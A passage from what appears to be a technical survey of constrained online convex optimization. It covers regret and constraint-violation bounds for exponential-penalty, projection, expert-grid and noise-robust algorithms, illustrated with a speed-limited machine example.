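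3. It forms the surrogate loss h_t(x) = W·f_t(x) + Φ′(Q_t)·[g_t(x)]_+.
4. It takes a projected gradient step on h_t, with step size η_t = D/√(2(‖∇_1‖² + … + ‖∇_t‖²)), where ∇_t is the gradient of h_t at x_t.

Φ is a potential like the Q²/2 of the drift-plus-penalty method. It can be any convex, non-decreasing function with Φ(0) = 0, and its slope Φ′(Q_t) serves as the multiplier. Sinha and Vaze choose

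Φ(x) = e^{λx} − 1, with λ = 1/(2√T) and W = 1.

The multiplier λe^{λQ_t} starts at λ and grows by a factor of e each time Q_t grows by 2√T.

Because the multiplier can become very large, nobody can tell in advance how steep the surrogate losses will be. The step size in line 4 adapts to the slopes seen so far, a method called AdaGrad. With shrinking steps, the proof for projected gradient descent bounds the regret by

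D²/(2η_t) + (η_1‖∇_1‖² + … + η_t‖∇_t‖²)/2.

For this choice of steps, the two terms add up to at most D√(2(‖∇_1‖² + … + ‖∇_t‖²)).

### One inequality for both bounds

Since Φ is convex, its tangent at Q_t lies on or below the graph. In round t the potential therefore grows by at most its slope at Q_t times the latest breach:

Φ(Q_t) − Φ(Q_{t−1}) ≤ Φ′(Q_t)·[g_t(x_t)]_+.

Now add W(f_t(x_t) − f_t(u)) to both sides, where u is a round-wise feasible comparator. Because [g_t(u)]_+ is zero, the right side becomes h_t(x_t) − h_t(u). Summing over the rounds up to t gives

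Φ(Q_t) + W·Regret_t(u) ≤ Regret′_t(u),

where Regret′ is the regret on the surrogate losses. This is an ordinary unconstrained problem, so the AdaGrad bound applies. The slope of h_τ is at most (W + Φ′(Q_τ))/(2D), and (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², so

Regret′_t(u) ≤ W√t + √(Φ′(Q_1)² + … + Φ′(Q_t)²) ≤ (W + Φ′(Q_t))√t.

The last step works because Q_t never falls, which makes the latest multiplier the largest. Together,

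Φ(Q_t) + W·Regret_t(u) ≤ (W + Φ′(Q_t))√t.

For the exponential potential, Φ′(Q_t)√t is e^{λQ_t}·√t/(2√T), which is at most half of e^{λQ_t}. With W = 1, this leaves

e^{λQ_t}/2 + Regret_t(u) ≤ √t + 1.

Dropping the first term and multiplying by 2GD to undo the scaling gives the regret bound:

Regret_t(u) ≤ 2GD(√t + 1) for every t up to T.

For the violation, regret is at least −T/2, so e^{λQ_T} is at most 2(1 + √T + T/2), which is below 2(1 + 2T). Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and undoing the scaling gives

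hard violation ≤ 4GD·ln(2(1 + 2T))·√T.

Up to the logarithm, this matches a lower bound that Sinha and Vaze prove for problems with at least T dimensions.

### Why the potential is exponential

With the quadratic potential Φ(x) = x², the same inequality gives only the T^{3/4} violation bound already known for a clipped queue. The term 2Q_t√t can exceed Q_t² by as much as t, so the weight W must be of order √T to keep regret at O(√T). In the violation bound, W multiplies the T/2 that a learner can gain by breaking the constraint.

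With Φ(x) = x^p, the weight has to be of order T^{(p−1)/2}, and the violation bound is of order T^{1/2 + 1/(2p)}, which grows more slowly with T as p increases. The table gives the results when the regret bound is O(√T).

| Potential | Weight on the loss | Bound on hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | T^{1/2} | T^{3/4} |
| Q⁴ | T^{3/2} | T^{5/8} |
| Q¹⁰ | T^{9/2} | T^{0.55} |
| e^{λQ} − 1 | 1 | T^{1/2} log T |

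The constants grow roughly in proportion to p, so setting p to about ln T would also give a bound of √T log T. The exponential gives this bound directly because its derivative is proportional to its value. The term Φ′(Q_t)√t is at most (Φ(Q_t) + 1)/2 for every Q_t, so the weight on the loss can stay at 1. The possible gain of T/2 still enters the proof, but the last step takes its logarithm instead of a root.

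In the machine example, the logarithm appears in the actual violation, not just in the proof. With T = 10,000 rounds, the multiplier starts at 0.005, and the penalty cannot slow the machine until the multiplier reaches 1. This takes a violation of 4√T·ln(2√T), or about 2,120. Starting from standstill, the machine reaches full speed in two steps and stays there for about 4,240 rounds. It then returns to the limit in fewer than 300 rounds and stays within about 0.013 of it. The hard violation is roughly 2,230, which is about half the guaranteed bound and more than the older methods incurred in the same example.

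### Strongly convex losses

Suppose every loss curves upwards at least as fast as (α/2)‖x‖². The surrogate loss then curves at least W times as fast, since adding a convex penalty cannot reduce the curvature. Gradient descent with steps 1/(Wαt) gives, this time without scaling the functions,

Φ(Q_t) + W·Regret_t(u) ≤ (G²/α)(1 + ln T)(W + Φ′(Q_t)²/W).

Here the multiplier appears squared, so a quadratic potential is the right choice. The squared slope of Φ(x) = x² is exactly 4Φ(x), whereas the squared slope of an exponential eventually outgrows the exponential itself. With W = 8(G²/α)(1 + ln T), the term with the multiplier is at most Q_t²/2, and the regret is at most (G²/α)(1 + ln T).

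The violation bound again depends on how negative regret can be. Regret is at least −GDT, so Q_T² is at most of order WT and hard violation is O(√(T log T/α)). The logarithm is now inside the square root because W only has to grow like log T. Sinha and Vaze give the bound in this form in their comparison of rates.

If regret is not negative at time T, the same inequality bounds hard violation by 4(G²/α)(1 + ln T). Sinha and Vaze call this result surprising because the constraints need not be strongly convex. For problems without constraints, they give examples of opponents against whom regret cannot be negative, such as one who repeats the same loss function in every round. Their argument compares the learner with its own average action, which may violate the constraint in a constrained problem. For example, a machine that always runs above its limit has negative regret even though its loss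 function never changes.

### Problems with no loss at all

When only the constraints matter, the learner gains nothing by violating them, and a weaker feasibility assumption is enough. Sinha and Vaze assume that some fixed action satisfies each constraint in total over every S consecutive rounds, like the window comparator of Liakopoulos and colleagues. Their algorithm uses a quadratic potential and an ordinary queue, which slack can shorten. Its interval violation is O(√(ST) + S), and the learner doesn't need to know S. For S = 100 and T = 10,000, this is of order 1,100. The algorithm of Liakopoulos and colleagues takes the window length as input, and its bound on the signed total, with losses present, was about 3,160 for the same S and T.

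The analysis also covers the case in which every fixed action violates some constraint. If the smallest interval violation of any fixed action is P times the largest possible constraint value, the learner's interval violation is O(P^{1/3}T^{2/3} + √T).

### A potential that changes over time

The parameter λ = 1/(2√T) depends on the horizon. The regret bound holds at every round t, but the violation bound is of order √T log T even for small t. Restarting with a doubled horizon would solve this, but each restart would discard everything learned so far.

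Sarkar and Sinha let λ_t shrink over time instead. This creates a new difficulty, because the potential e^{λ_tQ} − 1 can fall even though no violation has been undone, and the proof needs it never to fall. Their solution is to enlarge the running total by the factor that λ_t loses:

Q_t = (λ_{t−1}/λ_t)·Q_{t−1} + [g_t(x_t)]_+.

The product λ_tQ_t then never decreases, and Q_t is still at least the hard violation so far, after the same scaling as before. The rest of the proof goes through if λ_1² + … + λ_t² stays below 1/4. With a known horizon, the constant λ = 1/(2√T) gives a sum of exactly 1/4 after T rounds. Without one, the squares have to have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, so λ_t must shrink slightly faster than 1/√t. Sarkar and Sinha take

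λ_t = 1/(4√t·√(ln t + 1)·(ln(ln t + 1) + 1)).

The regret bound remains 2GD(√t + 1), while hard violation is O(√t·(log t)^{3/2}·log log t) at every t. The logarithmic factors are large in practice. For the machine, the violation bound exceeds the largest possible violation until about round 20 million.

A variant of the algorithm replaces t in these formulas with the sum of the squared slopes of [g_τ]_+ at the chosen actions. The slope is zero in any round where the learner satisfies the constraint, so if the learner violates it in N rounds, the hard violation is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors.

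### Forecasts of the next functions

Lekeufack and Jordan suppose that the learner can forecast the gradients of the next loss and constraint before it acts. For the losses they measure the total forecast error by

E_T(f) = the sum over all rounds of ‖∇f_t(x_t) − forecast of ∇f_t(x_t)‖²,

and for the clipped constraints by the same sum, E_T(g⁺). Regret is O(√E_T(f)) and hard violation is O(√E_T(g⁺)·log T). If every forecast is off by 0.1, each error sum is T/100, and its square root is a tenth of √T. Useless forecasts make the sums proportional to T, which brings back the rates of Sinha and Vaze. Qiu and Wei had a similar result for fixed constraints.

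The algorithm applies an optimistic form of gradient descent, which uses the forecasts, to the surrogate losses. To forecast the next surrogate loss, the learner needs its multiplier, but in the original algorithm this depends on the next breach. Lekeufack and Jordan therefore let the multiplier lag by one round. In the inequality for both bounds, this adds

[g_1(x_1)]_+·(Φ′(Q_2) − Φ′(Q_1)) + … + [g_t(x_t)]_+·(Φ′(Q_{t+1}) − Φ′(Q_t)),

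where Q_t now counts only the breaches before round t. The differences add up to at most Φ′(Q_{t+1}), so the whole sum is at most the largest single breach times the latest multiplier. For small λ, the potential is large enough to absorb it.

The best λ depends on the total forecast error, which nobody knows beforehand. Lekeufack and Jordan handle this with restarts, and Sarkar and Sinha avoid restarts by setting λ_t based on the errors observed so far.

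### Random constraints without Slater's condition

None of these methods competes with an action that is feasible only on average, such as a speed of 0.5 when the machine's limit is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Clipping raises this speed's average constraint value from zero to 0.05, which adds up to a hard violation of about 500 over 10,000 rounds. A learner with sublinear regret against this speed must also accumulate about 0.05 of hard violation per round, so for random constraints the guarantee has to bound the signed total.

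Without clipping, slack can reduce Q_t, and the latest multiplier is no longer the largest. Write M_t for the multiplier λ_te^{λ_tQ_t} and S_t for √(M_1² + … + M_t²). The earlier proof bounded S_t by M_t√t, which now fails, for example after a long run of slack. Yu and colleagues keep S_t in the inequality and cancel it by subtracting a term R_t from the running total:

Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) − R_t, where R_t = 12λ_tB² + 4GD(S_t − S_{t−1})/M_t.

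B again bounds the absolute value of the constraint functions. The learner does not need to know the horizon, because λ_t is of order 1/√t. Q_t may become negative, but an exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so the multiplier M_t stays positive and the surrogate loss f_t + M_tg_t stays convex. A quadratic potential would have a negative slope when Q_t is negative.

Subtracting R_t lowers the growth of the potential in round t by at least M_tR_t/2. (The first part of R_t covers the error from replacing the exponential by its tangent.) Over all rounds, the second part contributes

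2GD[(S_1 − S_0) + … + (S_t − S_{t−1})] = 2GD·S_t,

which is exactly the term that AdaGrad's regret bound adds for the multipliers. What remains is

Regret_t(u) + Φ_{t+1}(Q_{t+1}) ≤ [M_1g_1(u) + … + M_tg_t(u)] + 2GD√t + ln t + 1 + D.

As in Yu, Neely and Wei's analysis, each product in the brackets has an expected value of at most zero. Since Φ is never below −1, the expected regret is at most 2GD√t + ln t + 2 + D, or about 212 for the machine over 10,000 rounds. But R_t now lowers the running total, so the proof needs no margin ε.

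The subtracted terms add to the signed violation, which is now Q_{T+1} + R_1 + … + R_T. The exponential potential keeps the expected value of Q_{T+1} at O(√T log T), as before. With a constant multiplier, (S_t − S_{t−1})/M_t would be √t − √(t−1), and these differences sum to √T. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected total of the R_t is O(√(T log T)) when the multiplier changes. The expected signed violation is therefore O(√T log T), with no factor of 1/ε. Earlier work had weakened Slater's condition to the assumption that the Lagrange multipliers are bounded, but its violation bound still depended on the size of that bound.

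A bound in expectation still allows the sum of the products M_τg_τ(u) to be large in some runs. A concentration inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum is at most of order B·√((1 + S_t²)·log(1/δ)), ignoring a double logarithm. This bound is again roughly proportional to S_t, so Yu and colleagues enlarge R_t enough to cancel it as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is then O(√T + √log(1/δ)), and signed violation is O(√T log(T/δ) + (log(T/δ))^{3/2}).

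For strongly convex losses, the expected regret falls to O(log T), while the violation bound stays the same. The method also works for adversarial constraints if the learner clips the constraint functions at zero and is compared only with actions that are feasible in every round. It then has O(√T) regret and O(√T log T) hard violation without knowing the horizon. These bounds avoid the extra logarithmic factors in Sarkar and Sinha's bound.

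## Projecting onto the constraints seen so far, and how small violation can get

The exponential-penalty algorithm kept the machine at full speed for about 4,240 rounds, although the first round had revealed the limit. *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) proves that this algorithm can have a hard violation of order √T log T even in one dimension, with the same loss and constraint in every round. The paper proposes an algorithm that stores every constraint revealed so far.

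Let C_t be the set of actions in X that satisfy the constraint of round t, and let S_t be the set of actions that satisfy the first t constraints, so S_t is the intersection of C_1, …, C_t, and S_0 is X. After round t, the learner takes a gradient step on the latest loss and projects onto S_t:

x_{t+1} = the point of S_t nearest to x_t − η_t∇_t, with η_t = D/(G√t).

Projecting onto S_t gives the same regret bound as without constraints. A comparator u that is feasible in every round lies in every S_t, so no projection moves the action farther from u, and the usual proof bounds the regret by (3/2)GD√T. CLASP instead projects only onto the latest set, C_t.

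The action x_t lies in S_{t−1}, so it satisfies all earlier constraints. It violates the constraint of round t only if the new set C_t cuts it off. Write p_t for the distance from x_t to S_t. As in the analysis of CLASP, each violation is at most G times this distance, so

hard violation ≤ G·(p_1 + … + p_T).

If the limit stays at 0.5, a machine that starts at full speed exceeds it by 0.5 in the first round and never again, whereas the exponential penalty led to a hard violation of about 2,230. If the limit later drops to 0.1, the machine exceeds it once more, by at most 0.4. The machine then runs at 0.1 or less in every remaining round, as does the round-wise feasible comparator, even if the limit returns to 0.5 in 99 rounds out of 100. If no action satisfies every constraint, S_t eventually becomes empty and the algorithm has no next action.

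### Intervals, balls and boxes

In one dimension, S_t is an interval. A new constraint that cuts off the learner's action at distance p_t removes at least that much of the interval's length. The interval starts with length D, so hard violation is at most GD for every horizon.

Vaze and Sinha also state a constant bound when every S_t is a ball or an axis-aligned box. In the box case, projection changes each coordinate separately, by at most the amount that the new constraint removed from that side. The distances p_t therefore add up to at most the sum of the side lengths of X. If X is a box with diagonal D, that sum is at most √d·D, where d is the number of dimensions.

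Suppose each S_t is a ball of radius r_t. Since S_t lies inside S_{t−1}, their centres are at most r_{t−1} − r_t apart. Every point of S_{t−1} is therefore within 2(r_{t−1} − r_t) of S_t. These distances add up to at most 2r_0, which is D, in any dimension.

For other shapes, Vaze and Sinha track the average width of S_t, taken over all directions. Their violation bound depends on the shapes of the sets and the distances between successive sets, and they give no value that covers every case. They therefore combine the method with the exponential-penalty algorithm, switching to it if necessary to keep the violation within O(√T log T).

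### Perimeter and area

In two dimensions, the average width is the perimeter divided by π. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) improved the bound for this case by tracking the area as well as the perimeter.

Suppose a new constraint cuts off x_t at distance p. Draw the line through the nearest point of S_t at right angles to the projection. All of S_t lies beyond this line. Let w be the length of the part of the line inside S_{t−1}. The triangle formed by this part and x_t belonged to S_{t−1} but does not belong to S_t, so

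area falls by at least pw/2, and perimeter falls by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

For p = 0.01 and w = 1, the guaranteed fall in perimeter is only about 0.0001, but the area falls by at least 0.005. For w = 0.01, the guaranteed fall in area is only 0.00005, but the perimeter falls by at least 0.006. A wide cut mainly reduces the area, and a narrow one mainly reduces the perimeter. For every w,

perimeter + (2/D)·area falls by at least p^{3/2}/√(2D).

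This quantity starts at no more than 3πD/2 and never becomes negative, so the sum of all p_t^{3/2} is at most about 6.7·D^{3/2}. For a given value of that sum, p_1 + … + p_T is largest when all the distances are equal. By Hölder's inequality, which expresses this,

hard violation ≤ 4GD·T^{1/3}.

Over a million rounds, the violation bound is 400GD, compared with about 61,000GD for the exponential penalty, and regret is still O(√T). According to Balasundaram and colleagues, researchers had widely believed that a learner with O(√T) regret could not keep violation below order √T in two or more dimensions.

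The proof does not extend directly to three dimensions. Balasundaram and colleagues report that the obvious replacements, such as surface area and volume, give violation bounds worse than √T. They conjecture that the true violation in two dimensions is O(1).

### Self-contracted paths

A different geometric idea works in every dimension. Suppose first that there are no losses, so the learner only projects. Its position x_u in some later round u satisfies all constraints from before that round. Every earlier projection is therefore onto a set that contains x_u, and cannot take the action further from it. For any rounds s ≤ t ≤ u,

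‖x_t − x_u‖ ≤ ‖x_s − x_u‖.

A path with this property is self-contracted. *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (2020) cites a theorem that a bounded self-contracted path in d dimensions has length at most a constant times its diameter, where the constant depends only on d. Without losses, the learner moves only by projecting, so hard violation is at most a constant. Vaze and Sinha had stated a bound of the same order for this case.

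The constant has to grow with the dimension. In d − 1 dimensions, d points can all be at distance 1 from each other. A path that visits them in turn is self-contracted, with diameter 1 and length d − 1.

Losses disturb the property because each gradient step can increase the action's distance from its later positions by up to η_tG. The total length of these steps is at most 2D√T. In *Improved Guarantees for Constrained Online Convex Optimization via Self-Contraction*, Sarkar and Sinha (2026) bound this algorithm's hard violation by O(√T) in any fixed dimension, the same order as the total step length. This removes the log T factor from the earlier bound while keeping regret at O(√T).

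### Shrinking spheres

Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) then disproved the O(1) conjecture in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*. For every d ≥ 2, they construct losses and constraints for which the algorithm's hard violation is at least of order T^{(d−1)/(2d)}. (The abstract prints O, but the theorem has Ω, the symbol for a lower bound.)

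In the construction, X is a ball containing T^{1/d} concentric spheres, whose radii shrink in equal steps from the radius of X to half of it. On each sphere the opponent picks a sequence of about T^{(d−1)/(2d)} points, in which consecutive points are close but no two points are too close. It then leads the learner through all the points, starting with the outermost sphere.

1. A new constraint appears whose boundary touches the next smaller sphere directly below the learner's action. It cuts off a thin cap of the ball that contains this action but no other marked point that the learner has yet to visit. The violation is G times the gap between the two spheres, which is of order T^{−1/d}.
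2. The loss in this round is zero, so the projection moves the action straight down to the smaller sphere.
3. The constraint stays the same for about T^{(d−1)/(2d)} rounds, while linear losses pull the action in a straight line to the next marked point.

There are about T^{(d+1)/(2d)} points in all. Multiplying by the violation at each point gives a total violation of order T^{(d−1)/(2d)}. For d = 2 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, there are 1,000 circles with about 32 points each. The learner needs about 32 rounds to get from one point to the next, and the roughly 32,000 violations of 0.001 add up to about 32.

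The table compares the powers of T in the lower and upper bounds for this algorithm.

| Dimensions | Lower bound | Upper bound | Both at T = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^{1/4} | T^{1/3} | 32 and 100 |
| 3 | T^{1/3} | T^{1/2} | 100 and 1,000 |
| 10 | T^{0.45} | T^{1/2} | 501 and 1,000 |

The exponents of the upper and lower bounds converge as d grows, but the constants in the lower bound shrink extremely fast. With the constants used in the proof, the horizon in ten dimensions would have to exceed 10⁶¹ rounds before the construction had even one point per sphere.

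The gap at d = 2 is related to the rounds spent moving between points. The perimeter-and-area proof doesn't use the step size, so it covers any learner that always satisfies the constraints seen so far, even one that jumps across S_t in a single round. If the learner jumped to the next marked point each time, the opponent could make a new cut in every round. Over a million rounds it could use 10,000 circles with 100 points each, and the violations of 0.0001 each would add up to 100, which is T^{1/3}. A better upper bound for gradient descent therefore has to use the shortness of its steps. Balasundaram and colleagues had already said that their proof's weakness was treating each round separately. In four dimensions a jumping learner could reach a violation of order T^{3/5}, so even the √T bound depends on short steps there.

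### What no learner can avoid

The shrinking spheres give a lower bound for one algorithm. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze proved a general lower bound of order √d for both regret and hard violation, where d is the dimension. This bound reaches √T only when d is at least T. In two dimensions it is a constant, so it does not rule out a violation of O(T^{1/3}).

A box and a series of coin tosses are enough to show where √d comes from. Let X be a cube with diagonal D, so that each side has length D/√d, and let T be at least d. In round i, for the first d rounds, a coin toss decides whether coordinate i should be at its upper or its lower end. The constraint function is G times the distance from that end. Whatever the learner chooses, its expected violation is half a side times G, or GD/(2√d). Over d rounds this adds up to

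√d·GD/2.

One corner of the cube satisfies all the constraints. If the losses equal the constraint functions, this corner has zero total loss, so the learner's expected regret is also √d·GD/2. Every S_t in this example is a box, so the earlier bound of √d·GD applies to the projection algorithm and is within a factor of two of the best possible.

After d rounds the learner knows every coordinate of the corner, so the bound doesn't grow with T when the dimension is fixed. Worst-case regret must still be at least of order √T, even without constraints. Balasundaram and colleagues combine the two results by using half of the dimensions for each, which gives simultaneous lower bounds of order √T for regret and √d for violation.

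In two dimensions, this leaves a wide gap between a constant and T^{1/3}. Another algorithm might do better than gradient descent with projection, and one possible source of ideas is nested convex body chasing. In that problem, a learner sees each new set before choosing a point in it and tries to minimize its total movement. The best algorithms choose a point well inside the set, such as its centroid, so that later cuts are less likely to force a long move. Vaze and Sinha explain that this approach does not carry over directly, because the lowest losses may be near the boundary.

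### Accepting more regret

Sinha and Vaze (2025) reduce the violation in a different way in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, by accepting more regret. Their method has a parameter β between 0 and 1, and

regret is Õ(√(dT) + T^β) and hard violation is Õ(dT^{1−β}).

At β = 1/2, the regret and violation bounds are both of order √T in a fixed dimension d. When T = 10⁶, raising β to 3/4 increases the power of T in the regret bound from 1,000 to about 31,600 and reduces the power of T in the violation bound from 1,000 to about 32. Both bounds also contain constants, logarithms and factors that depend on d.

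Sinha and Vaze start with a problem in which the learner divides its weight among N experts, and losses and constraints are linear in the weights. For this problem, they obtain regret of O(√(T ln N) + T^β) and hard violation of Õ(T^{1−β} ln N). Their analysis uses a small-loss bound, which guarantees low regret when the comparator's total loss is low. Such a bound is useful for constraints because the clipped constraint functions sum to zero for a comparator that is feasible in every round.

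To apply this to a general set X, they cover it with finitely many points and treat each as an expert. A grid with spacing of order 1/T is enough, because moving the comparator to the nearest grid point changes its total loss and violation by only a constant. Such a grid has on the order of T^d points, and the logarithm of that number is of order d·log T, which explains the factors of d in the bounds.

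In two dimensions, the projection algorithm has O(√T) regret and O(T^{1/3}) violation. The newer tradeoff matches that violation exponent at β = 2/3, but its regret is then of order T^{2/3}. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Its violation bound is smaller than the projection algorithm's two-dimensional bound only for β above 2/3. In higher fixed dimensions, the projection algorithm's upper bound on violation is √T, so the newer tradeoff gives a smaller power of T for any β above 1/2.

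### The work per round

The methods differ more in computing time than in their rates. The table leaves out logarithms and constants, including those that depend on d.

| Method | Regret | Hard violation | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential penalty | T^{1/2} | T^{1/2} | One projection onto X |
| Projection onto S_t, one dimension | T^{1/2} | Constant | Updating two endpoints |
| Projection onto S_t, two dimensions | T^{1/2} | T^{1/3} | One projection onto up to t constraints |
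| Projection onto S_t, fixed d | T^{1/2} | T^{1/2} | One projection onto up to t constraints |
| Experts on a grid, β = 3/4 | T^{3/4} | T^{1/4} | Order T^d |

Balasundaram and colleagues, in their comparison, put the grid method's computation per round at order T^d. With a million rounds in two dimensions, that is about 10¹² operations per round, which is too many for most purposes. If the functions are smooth, meaning that their gradients change by at most M per unit of distance, a method by Sinha and Vaze needs far less computation and uses only gradients. Its regret is O(√(MT) + T^β) and its hard violation is Õ(MT^{1−β}).

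The same comparison lists one projection onto X per round for both the projection algorithm and the exponential penalty. This understates the work for the projection algorithm, which has to project onto S_t. For boxes, that projection is trivial because the learner stores two endpoints per coordinate. In general, S_t can involve t different constraints, so each projection is an optimization problem that can grow throughout the run. Vaze and Sinha also assume that the learner sees the whole function g_t or the whole set C_t, whereas the exponential penalty needs only the value and gradient of g_t at the chosen action.

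A learner with only that information can replace C_t by the half-space where the tangent of g_t at x_t is at most zero. This half-space contains C_t because g_t is convex, and its distance from x_t is at least the violation divided by G. The T^{1/3} proof therefore still works in two dimensions. Only rounds with a violation add a half-space, which can keep the list short. But a half-space may be larger than C_t, so if the same constraint returns, the learner can violate it again.

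## What noisy measurements of the constraint cost

All the algorithms above need the exact constraint value at the chosen action, or enough information to compute it. In practice a learner may have only a meter reading or an estimate from a sample. Suppose the machine runs at 0.5 and the meter shows an excess of 0.05. Either the limit was 0.45 in that round, or the meter was wrong.

Errors in the loss do much less harm. Adding a constant to a loss changes the learner's total and the comparator's total by the same amount, so regret doesn't change. The constant doesn't affect gradient descent either, because gradient descent uses only slopes. If the slopes are noisy but right on average, the errors mostly cancel. An error e_t adds ⟨e_t, u − x_t⟩ to the regret bound, and this term averages zero because the learner chose x_t before the error occurred. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds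 for Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and Mo, 2026) shows that, for strongly convex losses and errors with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the sum of these terms is at most σD√(2T ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ measures the size of the errors. For D = 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 300 at 99% confidence.

Adding a constant to a constraint function changes which actions are feasible but leaves its slope unchanged, so the learner needs constraint values to tell which actions are feasible. In Aggarwal's model, the learner receives noisy estimates of the loss's slope, the constraint's slope and the constraint's value after each round, all at the action it played. Each error has mean zero given the past and bounded variance. The comparator must satisfy the true constraint in every round.

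### Two machines with the same readings

The machine's loss is −x as before, and θ is a number between 0 and 1/2. Aggarwal compares two cases.

- In case A, the constraint function is x − 1/2 in every round, and the meter adds an error of +θ or −θ with equal probability.
- In case B, the meter is exact, but the constraint function itself is x − 1/2 + θ or x − 1/2 − θ with equal probability. The limit is therefore 1/2 − θ or 1/2 + θ.

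In both cases the meter shows x_t − 1/2 plus or minus θ at random, and the slopes are identical. No learner can distinguish the cases, however many rounds it plays, so its actions have the same distribution in both. But the best feasible speed is 1/2 in case A and 1/2 − θ in case B.

Write y for x_t − 1/2. In case A, the regret against a speed of 1/2 is −y in that round. In case B, the learner chooses its speed before the limit shifts, so its expected breach is

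V(y) = ([y − θ]_+ + [y + θ]_+)/2.

For every y,

−y + 2V(y) = max(θ, |y|) ≥ θ.

Between −θ and θ, only the second bracket in V is positive, so the left side is −y + y + θ = θ. Below −θ there is no breach, but the regret is more than θ. Above θ the left side is −y + 2y = y. Summing over all rounds gives

(expected regret in A) + 2·(expected hard violation in B) ≥ θT.

The larger of the two is therefore at least θT/3. For θ = 1/2 and a million rounds, this is about 166,667. A constant speed of 1/3 achieves this bound. In case A, this speed loses 1/6 per round. In case B, where the limit is now 0 or 1, it exceeds the limit by 1/3 in half the rounds, which also averages 1/6 per round.

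Case B does not depend on the limits being random, because for any learner, some fixed sequence of limits, chosen before play, causes as much expected violation as the random limits do on average. Knowing the slopes, or that standing still is always allowed, doesn't help the learner either. A learner that knew the meter was exact could avoid the problem, because it would recognize the lower limit the first time it occurred.

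Stradi and colleagues prove a sublinear bound on hard violation for random constraints. Their bound does not contradict this result, because they define violation as the positive part of the expected constraint value. In case B, a speed of 1/2 has an expected constraint value of zero, so it counts as no violation under their definition, even though it exceeds the actual limit by θ in half the rounds.

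### Gaussian noise that the learner knows

The argument above works only if the learner does not know the error distribution. Suppose instead it knows the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the limit also shifts by s in either direction, the readings have variance σ² + s² instead of σ², which the learner can detect in principle. But T readings determine the variance only to within about σ²/√T, so the learner cannot detect shifts much smaller than σ/T^{1/4}. If it ignores a shift of that size and runs at 1/2, it incurs a hard violation of order T^{3/4}.

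Aggarwal makes the shifts harder to detect by comparing two distributions with the same mean, the same variance and equal averages of further powers, but with different largest values. The best round-wise feasible speed depends only on the largest shift, and Gaussian noise blurs exactly that. When the averages agree for all powers up to 2ν − 1, the lower bound is of order T^{1−1/(4ν)}. Letting ν grow slowly with T gives a lower bound of order

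min(σ, 1)·T·(log log T/log T)²

on the larger of regret and hard violation. No learner can therefore keep both at order T^{0.99}, for example, although the theorem does not exclude order T/log T.

The constants in this bound are small. For σ = 1, the best choice of ν gives a bound of about 220 over a million rounds, which is less than √T. Over a billion rounds, it gives about 127,000, or four times √T. The bound of θT/3 for an unknown noise distribution is large even at short horizons.

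### Totals in which the errors cancel

Errors affect interval violation less. Over any interval of consecutive rounds, the sum of the readings differs from the true sum by the sum of the errors, and positive and negative errors offset each other. The largest such difference over all intervals is at most 4σ√T in expectation.

Clipping each reading at zero prevents positive and negative noise from cancelling. If the true value is zero and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the positive part of the reading averages about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.1, a machine running exactly at its limit for a million rounds would appear to have a hard violation of about 40,000. An algorithm that penalized this total would needlessly push the machine below its limit.

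Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, adds up signed readings instead. Its balance starts at Q_0 = 0, and round t goes as follows.

1. The learner sets the weight on the constraint to w_t = α(e^{αQ_{t−1}} − 1).
2. It plays x_t and receives the three noisy estimates.
3. It takes a gradient step using the loss slope plus w_t times the constraint slope, and projects onto X.
4. It cuts the constraint reading off at ±1/α and adds it to the balance, subtracts a small correction r_t, and resets the balance to zero if it has become negative.

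The weight depends only on earlier readings. If it used the latest one, an error in the constraint value could be correlated with an error in the slope from the same round, and their product might not average to zero. The cutoff in step 4 keeps one huge error from dominating the exponential, so it is enough for the errors to have finite variance.

The reset prevents early slack from hiding a later excess, as in the reserve that never fills above its capacity. The reset also requires a different potential. Sinha and Vaze's e^{λy} − 1 has a positive slope at zero, so each reset would add a term proportional to the slack discarded. LEDGER uses e^{αy} − αy − 1, whose slope at zero is zero, so a reset adds only a term proportional to the square of the step. The correction r_t, adapted from the term that Yu and colleagues subtract from their balance, cancels the term that arises from changing step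 sizes.

As with exact feedback, the proof bounds the sum of regret and potential. Since regret is at least −GDT, the expected value of e^{αQ_t} is at most of order T, and the expected largest balance is at most of order (log T)/α. The cutoff and the constant part of r_t add an amount of order αT to the interval violation. These two terms are of the same size when α is of order √(log T/T), which gives

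expected regret O(√T) and expected interval violation O(√(T log T)).

The result does not require Slater's condition, but the learner needs an upper bound on σ. The guarantee weakens if this bound is too high and no longer holds if it is too low.

The constants are again a problem. With D = G = σ = 1 and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees regret of at most about 4,400 and interval violation of at most about 130,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the violation bound is 11,282, although no learner's violation could exceed 10,000. Aggarwal warns that the bounds are "not safety certificates at moderate horizons". The slow start is visible in the machine example, where α is about 0.00094 over a million rounds and the weight reaches 1, the slope of the machine's loss, only when the balance is about 7,400. At full speed, the balance takes at least 15,000 rounds to get there if the errors cancel out.

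### Why the logarithm cannot go

Aggarwal shows that √(T log T) is the best possible order by using two fixed constraint functions, ρ(x − 1) and ρx, with a small slope ρ. The first allows every speed, and full speed is best, while the second allows only standing still. The functions have the same slope and their values differ by ρ, so the learner has to use Gaussian readings to distinguish between two averages.

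Mistaking the first constraint for the second from the start can cause regret of up to T. The learner must therefore keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/√T to keep expected regret at order √T. The learner cannot be that certain after T readings unless ρ is at least of order σ√(log T/T). When ρ is slightly below this threshold, the learner has to keep the machine running under the second constraint too, and the violation is of order ρT, or σ√(T log T).

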